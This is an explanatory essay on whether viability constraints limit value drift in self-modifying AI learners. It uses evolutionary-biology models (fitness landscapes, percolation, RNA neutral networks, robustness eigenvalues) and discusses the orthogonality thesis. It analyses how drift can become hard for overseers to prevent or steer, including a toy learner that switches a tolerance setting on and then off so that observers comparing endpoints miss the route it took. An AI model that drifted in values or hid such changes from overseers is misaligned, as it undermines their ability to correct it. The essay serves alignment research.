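# Does the need to stay viable limit which value changes a self-modifying learner can reach?

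## What it means for viability to limit value change

A self-modifying learner is a system whose later versions come from its own edits or from further training of the current version. Examples are an AI agent that rewrites its own code and a language model that a company trains further every few months. If an edit or a round of training breaks the system, the line of versions ends or somebody restores an earlier copy. A version is viable if it can keep working and can produce or become a next version, as judged by whatever test decides which versions survive.

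Such a learner also has values, meaning only dispositions that determine what it aims at or prefers, as far as its behaviour, stated choices or internal states show them. These can change over successive versions without anyone intending it, which is called value drift. The need to stay viable might limit drift to a narrow set of changes, which might make it easier to forecast, harder to correct, or both.

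A lineage of organisms also changes in small steps and has to survive each one, so evolutionary biologists have worked on a problem with the same structure for almost a century. Much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### Landscapes, maps and weights

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness, roughly an organism's success at leaving offspring, to every possible genotype (a full gene sequence). Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, trace the idea to Sewall Wright, who in 1932 described populations climbing a rugged terrain of peaks and valleys. Mutation changes the sequence, but selection acts on the observable traits the sequence produces. The rule linking sequences to traits is called the genotype–phenotype map. It is many-to-one, meaning that different sequences can produce the same trait. Many RNA sequences, for example, fold into the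 same shape.

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce error on examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of examples, usually to change its style, skills or conduct. The weights correspond loosely to the genotype and the model's behaviour to the phenotype. The analogy is loose because a training step moves all the weights together in a calculated direction, whereas mutations are mostly blind, and because a developer can keep backups.

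### Reachable values

A state *s* is the learner's complete code or weights, and *S* is the set of all states. *V* is the set of viable states, and *N*(*s*) is the set of states one allowed step away from *s*. A readout *v*(*s*) gives the values of a learner in state *s*. The reachable set *R*(*s*₀) contains every state *s* that can be reached from a viable state *s*₀ by a chain *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ = *s*, where every state is in *V* and each state after the first is in *N* of the previous one. The reachable values are *v*(*R*(*s*₀)).

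Biologists use nearly the same definition. In *On the accessibility of adaptive phenotypes of a bacterial metabolic network* (2009), a phenotype counts as accessible only if a path of viable phenotypes links it to the one the population started with. Each genotype lists 166 genes as on or off, and a model of the bacterium's metabolism computes how well that combination supports growth.

By definition, *v*(*S*) contains *v*(*V*), which contains *v*(*R*(*s*₀)). No viable version of the learner can have a value that is in *v*(*S*) but outside *v*(*V*). A value in *v*(*V*) but outside *v*(*R*(*s*₀)) belongs to versions that would be viable if built from scratch, but that this learner cannot reach. Viability explains why a value is out of reach only if the learner could reach it were every state viable. Otherwise, the limit comes from the steps the learner can take.

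The viability condition is weaker than the usual one in biology. Srivastava and colleagues' glossary defines an accessible path as one that gains fitness at every step, though work on genotype–phenotype maps also allows neutral steps. Here, each version only has to be viable. *R*(*s*₀) is therefore an outer limit, since a learner that keeps only improvements will reach fewer states than one that keeps anything that still runs.

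### A learner with three settings

Suppose a learner has three yes/no settings. The method *a* is how it works, the value *v* is what it aims at, and the tolerance *t* is whether its design lets *a* and *v* differ without a breakdown. The learner is viable if *a* = *v* or *t* = 1.

Suppose for now that *t* is stuck at 0, so that only *a* and *v* can change. Only two of the four combinations, (0,0) and (1,1), are viable. Changing *a* alone turns (0,0) into (1,0), and changing *v* alone turns it into (0,1), but neither is viable. A learner that starts at (0,0), changes one setting at a time and must stay viable will therefore always keep *v* = 0, even though (1,1) is viable and only two changes away.

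Now let *t* vary. All four states with *t* = 1 are viable, and so are (0,0,0) and (1,1,0), which makes six of the eight. From (0,0,0) the learner can switch on the tolerance and then change its value:

(0,0,0) → (0,0,1) → (0,1,1)

This takes the learner to *v* = 1 in two steps. If it then changes *a* and afterwards switches *t* off, it arrives at (1,1,0), and no trace of the tolerance remains. An observer who compared only the start and end points would see two changed settings and could easily conclude that the learner had jumped a gap, when it had gone around the gap in four steps.

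Extra settings have a similar effect in richer models. Srivastava and colleagues review studies in which allowing more variants at each position of a gene opens "extra-dimensional bypasses" to the highest peak. Loosening the test for which steps are allowed also helps. In *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, researchers ran random walks through the genotypes of digital organisms, requiring every step to preserve viability and the original traits. When they also accepted steps that added new traits, the average minimum distance between pairs of genotypes fell from 25.5 to 18 for the most complex phenotype.

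If *t* stays at 0 but the learner can change two settings at once, it can also get from (0,0) to (1,1) in a single step. This changes *N* but not the viable set. "Unreachable" therefore always means "unreachable by steps of a given size". For a trained model, the relevant step is all the change between two tests. A developer who tests only at the end of a fine-tuning run lets the model pass through any number of broken intermediate versions, while an agent that edits itself as it runs has to remain viable after each edit unless it keeps a copy it can restore.

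Populations can cross a gap without any double change. Nelson and Grishin (2019), in *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, start from the classic two-gene model, which matches the example without *t* except that a mismatch reduces fitness by *s* instead of killing. Each mutation alone is harmful, but the two together are neutral. In a large enough population, a few carriers of the first mutation linger, one of them acquires the second, and its descendants take over. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling. Nelson and Grishin simulated whole genes for very small proteins and measured how often a lineage had crossed a fitness valley. They scaled the valley's depth as 2*Ns*, where *N* is the population size. Over roughly the time scale of human evolution, about 3% of sampled genes had crossed a valley with a scaled depth greater than about 28, and extrapolating to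 longer genes raised that to about 10%.

That is a lot of crossings for such a deep barrier, but in most of the deepest ones, a second mutation at the same site replaced the harmful one with an amino acid similar to the original, so the lineage ended up close to where it started. A company that keeps many variants of a model running, including some slightly defective ones, resembles such a population, unlike a lone agent that stops permanently at its first failure.

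### Unreachable, improbable, hard to prevent

The remark that survival "constrains" values can carry three different meanings, and people often run them together.

To say that viability limits value change may mean that some values are unreachable, in the sense that they lie outside *v*(*R*(*s*₀)). A single viable path to a value refutes the claim that it is unreachable. Proving such a claim is much harder, because it requires checking every path or finding an argument that covers them all.

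The claim that viability limits value change may mean that some values are improbable, so that a viable path to them exists but the learner seldom takes it. Let *P*ₙ(*x*) be the chance that the learner has value *x* after *n* attempted changes. Suppose that in the three-setting example each attempt picks one setting at random, and the learner discards any change that would make it unviable. Starting from (0,0,0), it takes eight attempts on average to reach *v* = 1 for the first time. If only one attempt in a thousand is to change *t*, the average rises to about a thousand. Both cases have the same reachable set and the same long-run behaviour, in which the learner spends half its time at *v* = 1. A claim that a value is improbable therefore has no definite content unless it specifies a time horizon *n*.

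There is plenty of biological evidence for this weaker kind of limit. Cuesta, Manrubia and colleagues (2023), in *Entropic contribution to phenotype fitness*, argue that evolving populations can readily reach only phenotypes that many genotypes produce. As genotypes get longer, the number of attainable phenotypes grows, but they make up a smaller fraction of the total. The researchers also find that the resulting loss of fitness hardly matters for adaptation. We can conclude little about values from this, since two versions of a learner can work equally well and aim at different things.

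More paths to an outcome do not necessarily make it more likely. Srivastava and colleagues describe model landscapes where extra variants at each position greatly increased the number of accessible paths to the highest peak but lowered the probability of ending up there, because the number of paths to other places grew faster. They call this kind of probability "reachability", which is different from membership in *R*(*s*₀).

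Finally, it may mean that some value is both probable and hard to prevent. Let *u* stand for an intervention that an overseer can carry out, and *P*ₙᵘ(*x*) for the chance of *x* under that intervention. The value is hard to prevent if this chance stays high whatever *u* the overseer picks. In the example, *v* = 1 is easy to prevent because it never appears if the overseer holds *t* at 0. But if the learner has ten tolerance settings, any one of which is enough for *v* = 1, blocking nine of them only delays *v* = 1, and the learner is still there half the time in the long run. If the learner can change two settings at once, even blocking all ten does not prevent *v* = 1.

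### Predictability and steerability

A tight viability constraint can make a learner's values easier to predict but harder to steer. Predictability is how well an observer can forecast which values the learner will drift to, and steerability is how far a given amount of deliberate intervention changes which values it ends up with. An observer may be able to forecast the values without being able to change them, as the three-setting learner shows. With *t* stuck at 0, a forecast of *v* = 0 is always right, and an overseer who can only choose which single setting changes next cannot produce *v* = 1. With *t* free and changes random, a long-range forecast is no better than a coin toss, but the same overseer can get *v* = 1 in two steps or hold *v* = 0 indefinitely.

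*Towards evolutionary predictions* (Wortel, Agashe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes forecasting from evolutionary control, which includes both suppressing evolution and promoting it. Its clearest example of predictability is a group of 20 HIV patients on a single drug. In 19 of them, the virus became resistant within three months through the same mutation, because the drug had put nearly every other variant at a disadvantage. To stop a mutation they have forecast, doctors have to change the treatment, and with it the conditions for the virus's survival.

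Changing those conditions can alter which types a population can reach. *Steering Evolution with Sequential Therapy* simulates the evolution of antibiotic resistance using fitness landscapes for 15 drugs. When ampicillin is given first, bacteria can evolve to any of three peaks, and the most resistant type is the most likely of the three. Giving two other antibiotics first, in the right order, brings the population to a different peak, from which it can't reach the most resistant type under ampicillin. The wrong preceding drug makes resistance certain. For 3 of the 15 drugs, there was a single drug that, when given first, made the most resistant type unreachable in the simulations. In the notation above, the doctor leaves *N* unchanged and changes *V* several times in succession to influence what is reachable later.

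*Optimal evolutionary control for artificial selection on molecular phenotypes* (2019) provides grounds for a serious objection to treating the two properties as independent. It develops a theory of how to direct evolution towards a target when chance plays a part, and in that theory a lack of predictability limits how well any intervention can work. The action that looks best now may have poor consequences later, so the controller needs forecasts to choose well. The objection is sound, but it applies to forecasts of how the system will respond to an intervention, *P*ₙᵘ(*x*), rather than forecasts of undisturbed drift, *P*ₙ(*x*). The free three-setting learner, for example, drifts unpredictably but responds to a chosen change with complete reliability.

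A measurement from generative models gives some sense of how far possible and obtainable can come apart. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, split a user's shortfall in two. If *r** is the best score any output could get, *r*ₘ the best score among outputs the model can produce, and *r*ₕ the score of what the user actually obtains, then

*r** − *r*ₕ = (*r** − *r*ₘ) + (*r*ₘ − *r*ₕ)

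The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. To isolate the second, Vafa and colleagues showed people an image from one of ten image models and asked them to recreate it by prompting the same model, so the model could produce every target. Raters still judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and after five tries the last image beat the first only 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. The numbers don't transfer to value change, because the participants were users writing prompts, not developers changing values. The scoring doesn't transfer either. It counts a model with only one possible output as perfectly steerable, because users always get the best the model can do, but a learner with only one reachable value is not steerable at all in the sense that matters for correcting drift.

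### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can accompany almost any level of intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses it to argue against the assumption that a very intelligent machine would have human-like motives. We can conceive, for example, of a superintelligence whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis may seem to imply that a learner's values could drift anywhere.

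That does not follow, because the thesis concerns which combinations of goal and competence can exist. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, explicitly gives it the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that…", over the whole space of designs, and says that it need not hold for every architecture or every way of building agents. The thesis does not involve a starting state or steps. In the learner with *t* stuck at 0, both values occur among the viable states, so goal and competence combine freely, but neither version can turn into the other by single changes. Similarly, finding that some value is unreachable from today's models would not refute the thesis.

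Bostrom himself allows for a viability limit, though he doesn't call it that. He notes that minds able to modify themselves may face "dynamical constraints", since an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build.

On Yudkowsky's account, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis also holds that pursuing a goal brings no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. He accepts that any special difficulty in designing successors that share the goal would count against this claim. Critics challenge the claim on this point. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that strange minds are possible but denies that arbitrary goals would last through realistic training, competition and self-modification.

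Jessica Taylor raises a different doubt in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. Some combinations of goal and intelligence may be far more natural and likely than others, even if every combination is possible, and agents may not divide cleanly into a part that holds values and a part that holds beliefs. A system that first defined its goal in terms of everyday objects may have to restate it after learning better physics, and there may be no faithful translation. If Taylor is right, the three-setting example is too simple because it lets *a* change while *v* stays fixed. In a real learner, an improvement in method could change the values in the same step, so *v*(*s*) has to be read from the whole state rather than from a single setting.

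## Whether viable states connect into one region

In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith compared protein evolution to a word game. The player turns one word into another by changing a letter at a time, and every intermediate has to be a word too:

WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

Functional proteins correspond to the words, and most other amino acid sequences to gibberish. Maynard Smith reasoned that if evolution works by single mutations, functional proteins must form a continuous network, because a lineage with an isolated protein could never evolve another from it. A self-modifying learner faces the same requirement. The three-setting learner got stuck when its tolerance could not change, because its two remaining viable states were not neighbours. Real learners have far more than three settings, and the odds of getting stuck depend heavily on how many they have.

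### Percolation in holey landscapes

Suppose a learner has *L* two-way settings. It has 2^*L* possible states, and changing any one setting moves it to one of *L* neighbouring states. Suppose also that each state is viable with probability *p*, independently of the rest. Biologists call a landscape "holey" if genotypes in it are either viable or not, and this random version is nicknamed "Russian roulette". Kalirad, Burch and Azevedo (2024), in *Genetic drift promotes and recombination hinders speciation on holey fitness landscapes*, explain that most of the viable states connect only if *p* exceeds about 1/*L*, which physicists call the percolation threshold. Below it, the viable states form many small, unconnected clusters. Above it, one giant cluster contains most of them.

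The threshold comes from counting neighbours. A viable state has *pL* viable neighbours on average. Each of those has *L* − 1 neighbours besides the one the search came from, and so leads to about *pL* further viable states when *L* is large. After *n* steps the search has reached roughly (*pL*)^*n* new states. If *pL* is below 1, this number shrinks and the search dies out. If *pL* is above 1, the search may still die early through bad luck, but otherwise it keeps growing until it has spread through the whole space. (The argument ignores the fact that different orders of change can lead to the same state, which rarely matters early in the search.)

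If *L* = 100 and *p* = 0.02, a viable state has two viable neighbours on average. This is twice the threshold, so there is a giant cluster even though 98% of all states are lethal. About 13% of viable states have no viable neighbour (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13) and so lie outside it. The share *s* of viable states in the giant cluster satisfies *s* = 1 − e^(−2*s*), because a state is outside the cluster only if all its viable neighbours are too. This gives *s* ≈ 80%. With *p* = 0.005, the average cluster would have two states.

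Suppose one of the hundred settings is the learner's value. From any given viable state, changing that setting is fatal with probability 98%. But each viable change to another setting takes the learner to a new state, where changing the value has a separate 2% chance of being viable. On average, a learner in the giant cluster would have to go through about 50 different states to find one where it could change its value and survive. In this model, the need to stay viable delays a change of value but doesn't prevent it.

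The routes can be roundabout, however. Franke, Klözer and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways*, study direct routes between opposite corners of the space, which change each setting exactly once. Each of the *L*! possible orders passes through *L* − 1 intermediate states, so if both ends are viable, the expected number of viable direct routes is *L*! × *p*^(*L*−1). For *L* = 100 and *p* = 0.02, this is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Two opposite states in the giant cluster therefore almost certainly have no viable direct route between them, so a learner travelling from one to the other has to change some settings and later change them back.

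Doubling the number of settings, *L*, to 200, with *p* still at 0.02, raises the expected number of direct routes to about 6 × 10³⁶. This doesn't guarantee a route in any particular landscape, but simulations by Franke and colleagues support the conjecture that for any fixed *p* a direct route almost certainly exists once *L* is large enough. They also point out that with so many routes, two lineages that start from the same place will rarely take the same one, which makes the route hard to predict.

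### Neighbours that share a function

Viable states are not scattered at random in any realistic map, and four-letter words illustrate why. Scrabble lists contain roughly 4,000 of them, out of 456,976 possible strings. Each string has 100 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, so if words were scattered at random, a word would have about one neighbour that is also a word. WORE has at least twenty, including BORE, CORE, WIRE and WORN, because words share patterns of vowels and consonants that survive most single-letter changes.

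Enzymes behave similarly. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine letters of the gene for an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* needs for its metabolism. They made nearly all of the 262,144 possible variants and measured how well each grew in the presence of an antibiotic that attacks the enzyme. The enzyme did not work in 93% of the variants. Each variant has 27 neighbours, which differ from it by one letter. If the functional variants were scattered at random, each would have about two functional neighbours. The average is about 18, calculated from the number of links the paper reports.

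Because of this clustering, viable states may stay connected even if *p* falls as a system grows, which would otherwise undermine the percolation argument. If every added part is one more thing that can break, *p* could fall much faster than 1/*L*. Yubero, Manrubia and Aguirre (2017), in *The space of genotypes is a network of networks*, note that in some models nearly all long genotypes are lethal, but populations may still be able to move around because the share of lethal mutations near a viable genotype can be much lower than the share of lethal genotypes overall. We should therefore estimate how many neighbours of a viable state are viable. *Adaptive multiscapes* also relates this number to Maynard Smith's requirement, stating that a trait typically spreads through the whole space if the genotypes that produce it tolerate at least one mutation on average, as longer sequences usually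 do.

For a learner, this is encouraging or worrying depending on whether we want its values to stay the same. We can test a few thousand small edits to a working system and count how many leave it working, though nobody can usefully sample the space of all possible programs. Even if the count is high, we still don't know whether the viable states form one connected region.

### Rules that split a network

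Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011) provide the clearest evidence of splitting in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*. They used a computer to fold every possible 12-letter RNA sequence, about 16.8 million (4^12). About 85% did not fold. The rest folded into 57 different structures, and the researchers linked any two sequences that had the same structure and differed by one letter. Biologists call the set of sequences with a given structure its neutral network.

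A folded sequence had 16.74 neighbours with the same structure on average. If the folded sequences had been scattered at random, it would have had only 5.26 folded neighbours of any structure. Yet the 57 networks consisted of 645 separate subnetworks. Only two structures had all their sequences in a single connected network, and the others had between 2 and 42 subnetworks each.

Most of the large splits come from the rules for which RNA letters can pair. RNA folds when letters at different positions pair up, and the allowed pairs are G with C, A with U, and G with U. A single mutation can turn a G–C pair into G–U, and another can turn G–U into A–U. Turning G–C into C–G requires changing both letters, and the first change leaves G facing G or C facing C, which do not pair. The six ordered pairs therefore form two groups of three, and single mutations cannot lead from one group to the other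 without breaking the pair. For this reason alone, a structure with *k* pairs can have up to 2^*k* large pieces. Within a piece, the shortest route between two sequences is usually not much longer than the number of letters in which they differ.

The weak G–U pair matters a great deal here. Without it G–C could not turn into A–U either, and each pair would be cut off from all the others. Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026), in *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, compared all ten possible pairing rules for a four-letter alphabet and found that the rule strongly affects how often evolving populations reach the best structure. Under the natural rule, which was among the three most favourable, more than 80% did. (Their folding predictions also give 47 structures for 12-letter RNA where Aguirre and colleagues had 57, so the exact counts depend on the energy model.)

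A similar gap may run through the enzyme landscape. Nearly all functional variants have aspartic or glutamic acid at the middle of the three edited positions, but many have cysteine there. Changing cysteine to either acid takes at least two letter changes in the genetic code, and the variants in between have tyrosine or glycine at that position, which hardly ever works. Papkou and colleagues place 18,019 of the 18,029 functional variants in one connected network. But that network also includes non-functional variants that border a functional one, so it doesn't show that functional variants alone bridge the gap.

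These splits are compatible with the percolation result because the random model leaves out requirements that certain settings match. Suppose a learner has 100 settings, and only two of them, its method and its value, have to match. Half of all states are then viable, which is fifty times the threshold, and every viable state has 98 viable neighbours. The viable region is still in two pieces, one for each value, because changing the method or the value alone creates a mismatch, and none of the other 98 settings loosens the requirement.

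Adding dimensions helps only if some of them interact with the obstacle. Srivastava and colleagues describe a case in which adding dimensions makes uphill routes harder to find. In the NK model, a standard way of generating random fitness landscapes, the effect of each setting in a genotype depends on *K* others. If *K* stays fixed while the number of settings grows, the chance of finding an uphill route between distant genotypes falls to zero. This happens because small groups of settings form obstacles that changes elsewhere in the genotype can't remove, and longer genotypes contain more of these groups. In other models, longer genotypes make uphill routes more common.

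Whether viable states connect also depends on how strict the test of viability is. The RNA study allows a step only if the molecule keeps exactly the same structure. Aguirre and colleagues note that the networks of different structures are closely interwoven, so a test that accepted any folded molecule would probably join many of the 645 pieces. Some maps don't split at all. *A Family of Fitness Landscapes Modeled through Gene Regulatory Networks* proves that, in its model, gene networks with the same output always form a connected set.

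Anyone who claims that viability puts some value permanently out of a learner's reach therefore has to identify a requirement that, like the pairing rule, ties the value to another feature and that no other change to the system can relax. Showing that nearly all altered versions fail is not enough, since nearly all states also fail in the random example with the giant cluster.

### Clusters joined by few links

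Viable states can also form regions joined by only a few links, and this case may be the most relevant for value drift. Yubero and colleagues generated landscapes of 256 genotypes, each defined by eight two-way settings, and treated every genotype below a fitness cutoff as lethal. With a high cutoff, the viable genotypes behaved like two networks joined by a handful of links, mostly between genotypes that were rare in the population. With a low cutoff, there were many links between common genotypes.

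The researchers then changed the environment gradually, in 100 steps, so that the highest fitness shifted from one network to the other. The population moved smoothly when links were plentiful, but when they were scarce it stayed put for a long time and then moved almost all at once. Some small populations never moved and died out as conditions in the old network got worse, although mutations could have taken them to a network where they would have survived. Survival was most likely at an intermediate mutation rate, since low rates produced too few variants to find a link and very high rates destroyed the fittest variants.

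A landscape of 256 genotypes is tiny, and it is unclear how common such bottlenecks are in large spaces. But a bottleneck can delay a value change without preventing it. For example, a learner with 20 settings might wander at random through a cluster of 1,000 viable states, only one of which has a link to a second cluster where the learner's value is different. If it moves around the first cluster quickly, it is at the linking state about one time in 1,000 and picks the right setting to change one time in 20, so crossing takes about 20,000 attempted changes. An observer who saw no drift in 5,000 attempts would have little evidence that the second value is unreachable. With ten links, crossing would take about 2,000 attempts.

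### Routes that exist and routes that lineages take

Biologists use "navigability" to mean how easily an evolving population can move through a fitness landscape. Studies of it mostly look for paths along which fitness never decreases. A learner that only has to stay viable can also take these paths.

In *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026) summarise simulations by Greenbury and colleagues (2022), who took three biologically realistic maps from genotype to trait, assigned fitness to the traits at random and picked a random trait as the best. The features that most such maps share, including large neutral networks that border many others, made routes to the best trait more common, even though random fitness ought to produce plenty of dead ends. Srivastava and colleagues show that if a connected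 set of genotypes with the same trait borders *e* other traits and fitness is random, each of the *e* + 1 traits is equally likely to be the fittest. The set is therefore a dead end with probability 1/(*e* + 1), or one in ten if it borders nine other traits.

The enzyme landscape is the best test on measured data. It has 514 peaks, about as many as a completely random landscape would have, and most of them are low. Yet in simulations, more than 75% of evolving populations reached one of the 74 high peaks. The shortest uphill route to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if no detours had been needed.

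Individual routes were much less reliable. The share of shortest routes to a peak that went uphill all the way fell from 86% at two mutations away to 21% at five and 1% at nine. But nine changes can be made in 362,880 different orders, so 1% still leaves more than 3,000 routes. Papkou and colleagues conclude that ruggedness did not stop populations from adapting but made it hard to predict which peak they would reach, since most could reach several. If values vary in the same way among versions of a learner that work equally well, it would be easy to forecast the learner's competence but not its values.

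Other maps have routes that lineages hardly ever take. Srivastava and colleagues describe one such map, Biomorphs, which turns a short list of numbers into branching figures. When similar figures had similar fitness, a route to the target usually existed, but very few simulated populations reached the target. On average, 68% of the walks they report for this landscape ended on a local peak, and 32% were still wandering after a million steps. This may be partly because simple figures are far more common than complex ones, a bias that can keep a population from a target it could in principle reach.

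A landscape with few local peaks can still be hard to cross. In *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis*, Chaturvedi (2026) passed genotypes through layers of simple switches, each taking a majority vote of three inputs from the layer below. In maps with 4,096 switches per layer, reducing the number of layers from 32 to 16 and then to 8 left fewer local peaks but made uphill routes from low to high fitness harder to find. The search had a cutoff, so some of the missing routes may exist but be too long for it to find.

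The length of a path can itself be a serious obstacle. Srivastava and colleagues cite a landscape that the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev constructed with 120 settings and a single peak. A population that took the best available step every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. Nobody knows whether landscapes like this occur in nature.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose measuring navigability by outcomes, weighting each peak by how often simulated populations reach it. The equivalent for a learner would be to run many copies from the same starting point and record their final values. This requires no map of the viable region and can reveal narrow links that a single run would probably miss. In the example with one link out of a cluster of 1,000 states, if a hundred copies each attempted 1,000 changes, about five would cross.

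## Where change accumulates inside a viable region

A learner that can reach every state in a viable region may still spend far more time in some states than in others. Three effects known from biology can cause this. Large populations gather in states with many viable neighbours. When copying is error-prone, a mediocre design that tolerates errors can displace a better one that doesn't. And a trait that many mutations produce usually appears long before one that few produce, so it may take over first.

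### The eigenvalue result

*Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) works out how a large population spreads over a network of viable states that are all equally good. In the model, each state has *K* possible single changes. Each generation, all viable individuals leave the same number of copies, and each copy has probability *μ* of carrying one random change. Copies that land in an unviable state die.

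Let *x*ₛ be the share of the population in state *s*. After one generation, the number of individuals in *s* is proportional to

(1 − *μ*)*x*ₛ + (*μ*/*K*) Σ*x*ₜ

where the sum runs over the viable neighbours *t* of *s*. The first term counts unchanged copies, and the second counts changed copies that arrive from next door. If ⟨*d*⟩ is the mean number of viable neighbours per individual, a fraction 1 − *μ* + *μ*⟨*d*⟩/*K* of all copies survive. Once the shares have settled, the number in *s* must be this fraction of *x*ₛ. The 1 − *μ* terms cancel, then the factors *μ*/*K* cancel too, and for every state

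Σ*x*ₜ = ⟨*d*⟩*x*ₛ

The adjacency matrix of the network has a row and a column for each viable state, with a 1 where two states are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. In the equation, multiplying the list of shares by this matrix only rescales the list by the factor ⟨*d*⟩, which makes the list an eigenvector of the matrix and ⟨*d*⟩ its eigenvalue. Shares can't be negative, and in a connected network only the largest eigenvalue has an eigenvector without negative entries. The mean number of viable neighbours in the population, ⟨*d*⟩, is therefore the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. The mutation rate no longer appears in the equation, so the shape of the network alone determines where the population settles.

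All viable individuals copy themselves equally fast, but one with many viable neighbours loses fewer offspring to fatal changes. If those neighbours also have many viable neighbours, it loses fewer grandchildren too. The population therefore ends up with more robustness (the share of small changes that leave a system's function intact) than it would have if it were spread evenly across the viable states.

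Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters that had to fold into one particular structure. Their network had 51,028 sequences with an average of 12.0 viable neighbours out of a possible 54, and its largest eigenvalue was about 15.7. Populations of 10,000 converged on an average of 15.7 viable neighbours, whether they started from a sequence with 24 or from one with 5. This made them 31% more robust than a population spread evenly across the network.

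### Robustness and values in the three-setting learner

The learner with three yes/no settings, which is viable if its method *a* matches its value *v* or its tolerance *t* is on, is small enough to solve by hand. Two of its six viable states have three viable neighbours, two have two, and two have one. By symmetry, the states in each pair have equal shares, which we can call *x*, *y* and *z*. The equation above then becomes

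⟨*d*⟩*x* = 2*y* + *z*,  ⟨*d*⟩*y* = 2*x*,  ⟨*d*⟩*z* = *x*

Substituting the last two into the first gives ⟨*d*⟩² = 5, so the mean number of viable neighbours is √5 ≈ 2.24. With an even spread it would be 2.

| State (*a*, *v*, *t*) | Viable neighbours | Share in an even spread | Share of a large population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0,0) | 1 | 16.7% | 9.5% |
| (0,0,1) | 3 | 16.7% | 21.4% |
| (1,0,1) | 2 | 16.7% | 19.1% |
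| (0,1,1) | 2 | 16.7% | 19.1% |
| (1,1,1) | 3 | 16.7% | 21.4% |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 16.7% | 9.5% |

Tolerant states hold 81% of the population instead of 67%, but exactly half the population still holds each value. An observer could predict that most learners will become tolerant, but not what they will aim at.

Now make (0,1,1) lethal, so that a learner can no longer combine the old method with the new value. The five remaining states form a chain:

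(0,0,0) – (0,0,1) – (1,0,1) – (1,1,1) – (1,1,0)

Three of the five states have *v* = 0, so an even spread would put 60% of the population there. In a large population, the share is 63%, because the middle state of the chain is the best connected and has *v* = 0. The value now has a weak preferred direction.

A stronger link between value and robustness has a much larger effect. Suppose a learner with *v* = 0 works whatever its five other settings are, but a learner with *v* = 1 works only if all five are off. Only one of the 33 viable states then has *v* = 1. An even spread would put 3% of the population in that state, but the eigenvalue calculation puts about 0.65% there. In a large population, then, value drift is predictable to the extent that some values leave more of the rest of the system free to change.

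### One lineage or many

This gathering requires many new mutants in every generation. A population of *M* individuals produces *Mμ* of them. If *Mμ* is far below 1, all individuals have the same genotype nearly all the time. Occasionally a mutant appears, and it either dies out or eventually replaces the rest. A viable mutant replaces the rest with probability 1/*M*. The population therefore moves through the network as a single walker. Moves between two neighbouring states are equally likely in both directions, so in the long run the walker spends equal time in every state. In the RNA simulations, populations with *Mμ* below 1 had about 12.0 viable neighbours on average, and the full effect appeared only at an *Mμ* of about 500.

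A lone learner that tries random changes and restores the previous version after each failure is also a single walker. In the three-setting example, its tolerance is on 67% of the time. If (0,1,1) is lethal, it has *v* = 0 for 60% of the time. A company that trains one flagship model after another is closer to this case than to a large population.

A log with one entry per accepted edit can hide this, because it leaves out the time a lone learner spends waiting, which is longest in states where most changes fail. The number of entries for a state is proportional to its number of viable neighbours, so the three-setting learner's tolerance would be on in 83% of entries. The log therefore makes the learner's history look more robust than it would if each state were weighted by the time spent in it.

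The outcome changes again if learners have no backups and each stops for good at its first fatal change. Among a huge number of such learners running independently, the shares of those still running after a long time obey the eigenvalue equation. This holds even though the learners never copied themselves or competed, because copying in the derivation only replaces learners that were lost. Smerlak (2021), in *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk*, draws the same connection between a large evolving population and a random walk known never to have left the viable network. Agents that have lasted a long time without backups should therefore be unusually robust simply because the fragile ones are gone.

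Laboratory evidence also suggests that population size matters. In *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) evolved an enzyme under a fixed requirement that mutants keep at least 75% of the parent's activity. In one large population, they tested 435 mutants per generation and let every functional one contribute equally to the next. In each of 22 separate lineages, they tested one mutant per generation and kept the previous version if it failed. By the end, 50% of new mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the single lineages. The parent had started at 48%, so most of the gap comes from the single lineages losing robustness. The large population's enzymes were also more stable. The extra stability let them absorb more damaging mutations, much as the tolerance setting does for the learner,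 but did not help them meet the activity requirement. Bloom and colleagues ran the large population only once, reasoning that chance matters little at that size.

A state's share of a population depends on its neighbours' neighbours and ultimately on the whole network, so counting viable neighbours isn't enough to predict where a population will gather. Smerlak replayed Maynard Smith's word game with a connected network of 2,268 four-letter words. In a large population at equilibrium, 420 of the words hold 90% of the individuals, and SAYS is 10,000 times as common as SEED even though each has 21 neighbours. Testing small edits to a learner would therefore show how robust it is now but not whether it is near the centre of its region.

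Larger populations can be worse at reaching some states. In Smerlak's simulations, populations of 100 that started at OPUS were more likely to reach ARTS within 10,000 generations than populations of 1,000. The route runs along a narrow ridge of words, and the larger populations moved into the well-connected core before crossing it. When ARTS did appear, it was in the first few generations. If copies of a learner compete with one another, running more of them doesn't necessarily make a rare value more likely to appear.

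### Survival of the flattest

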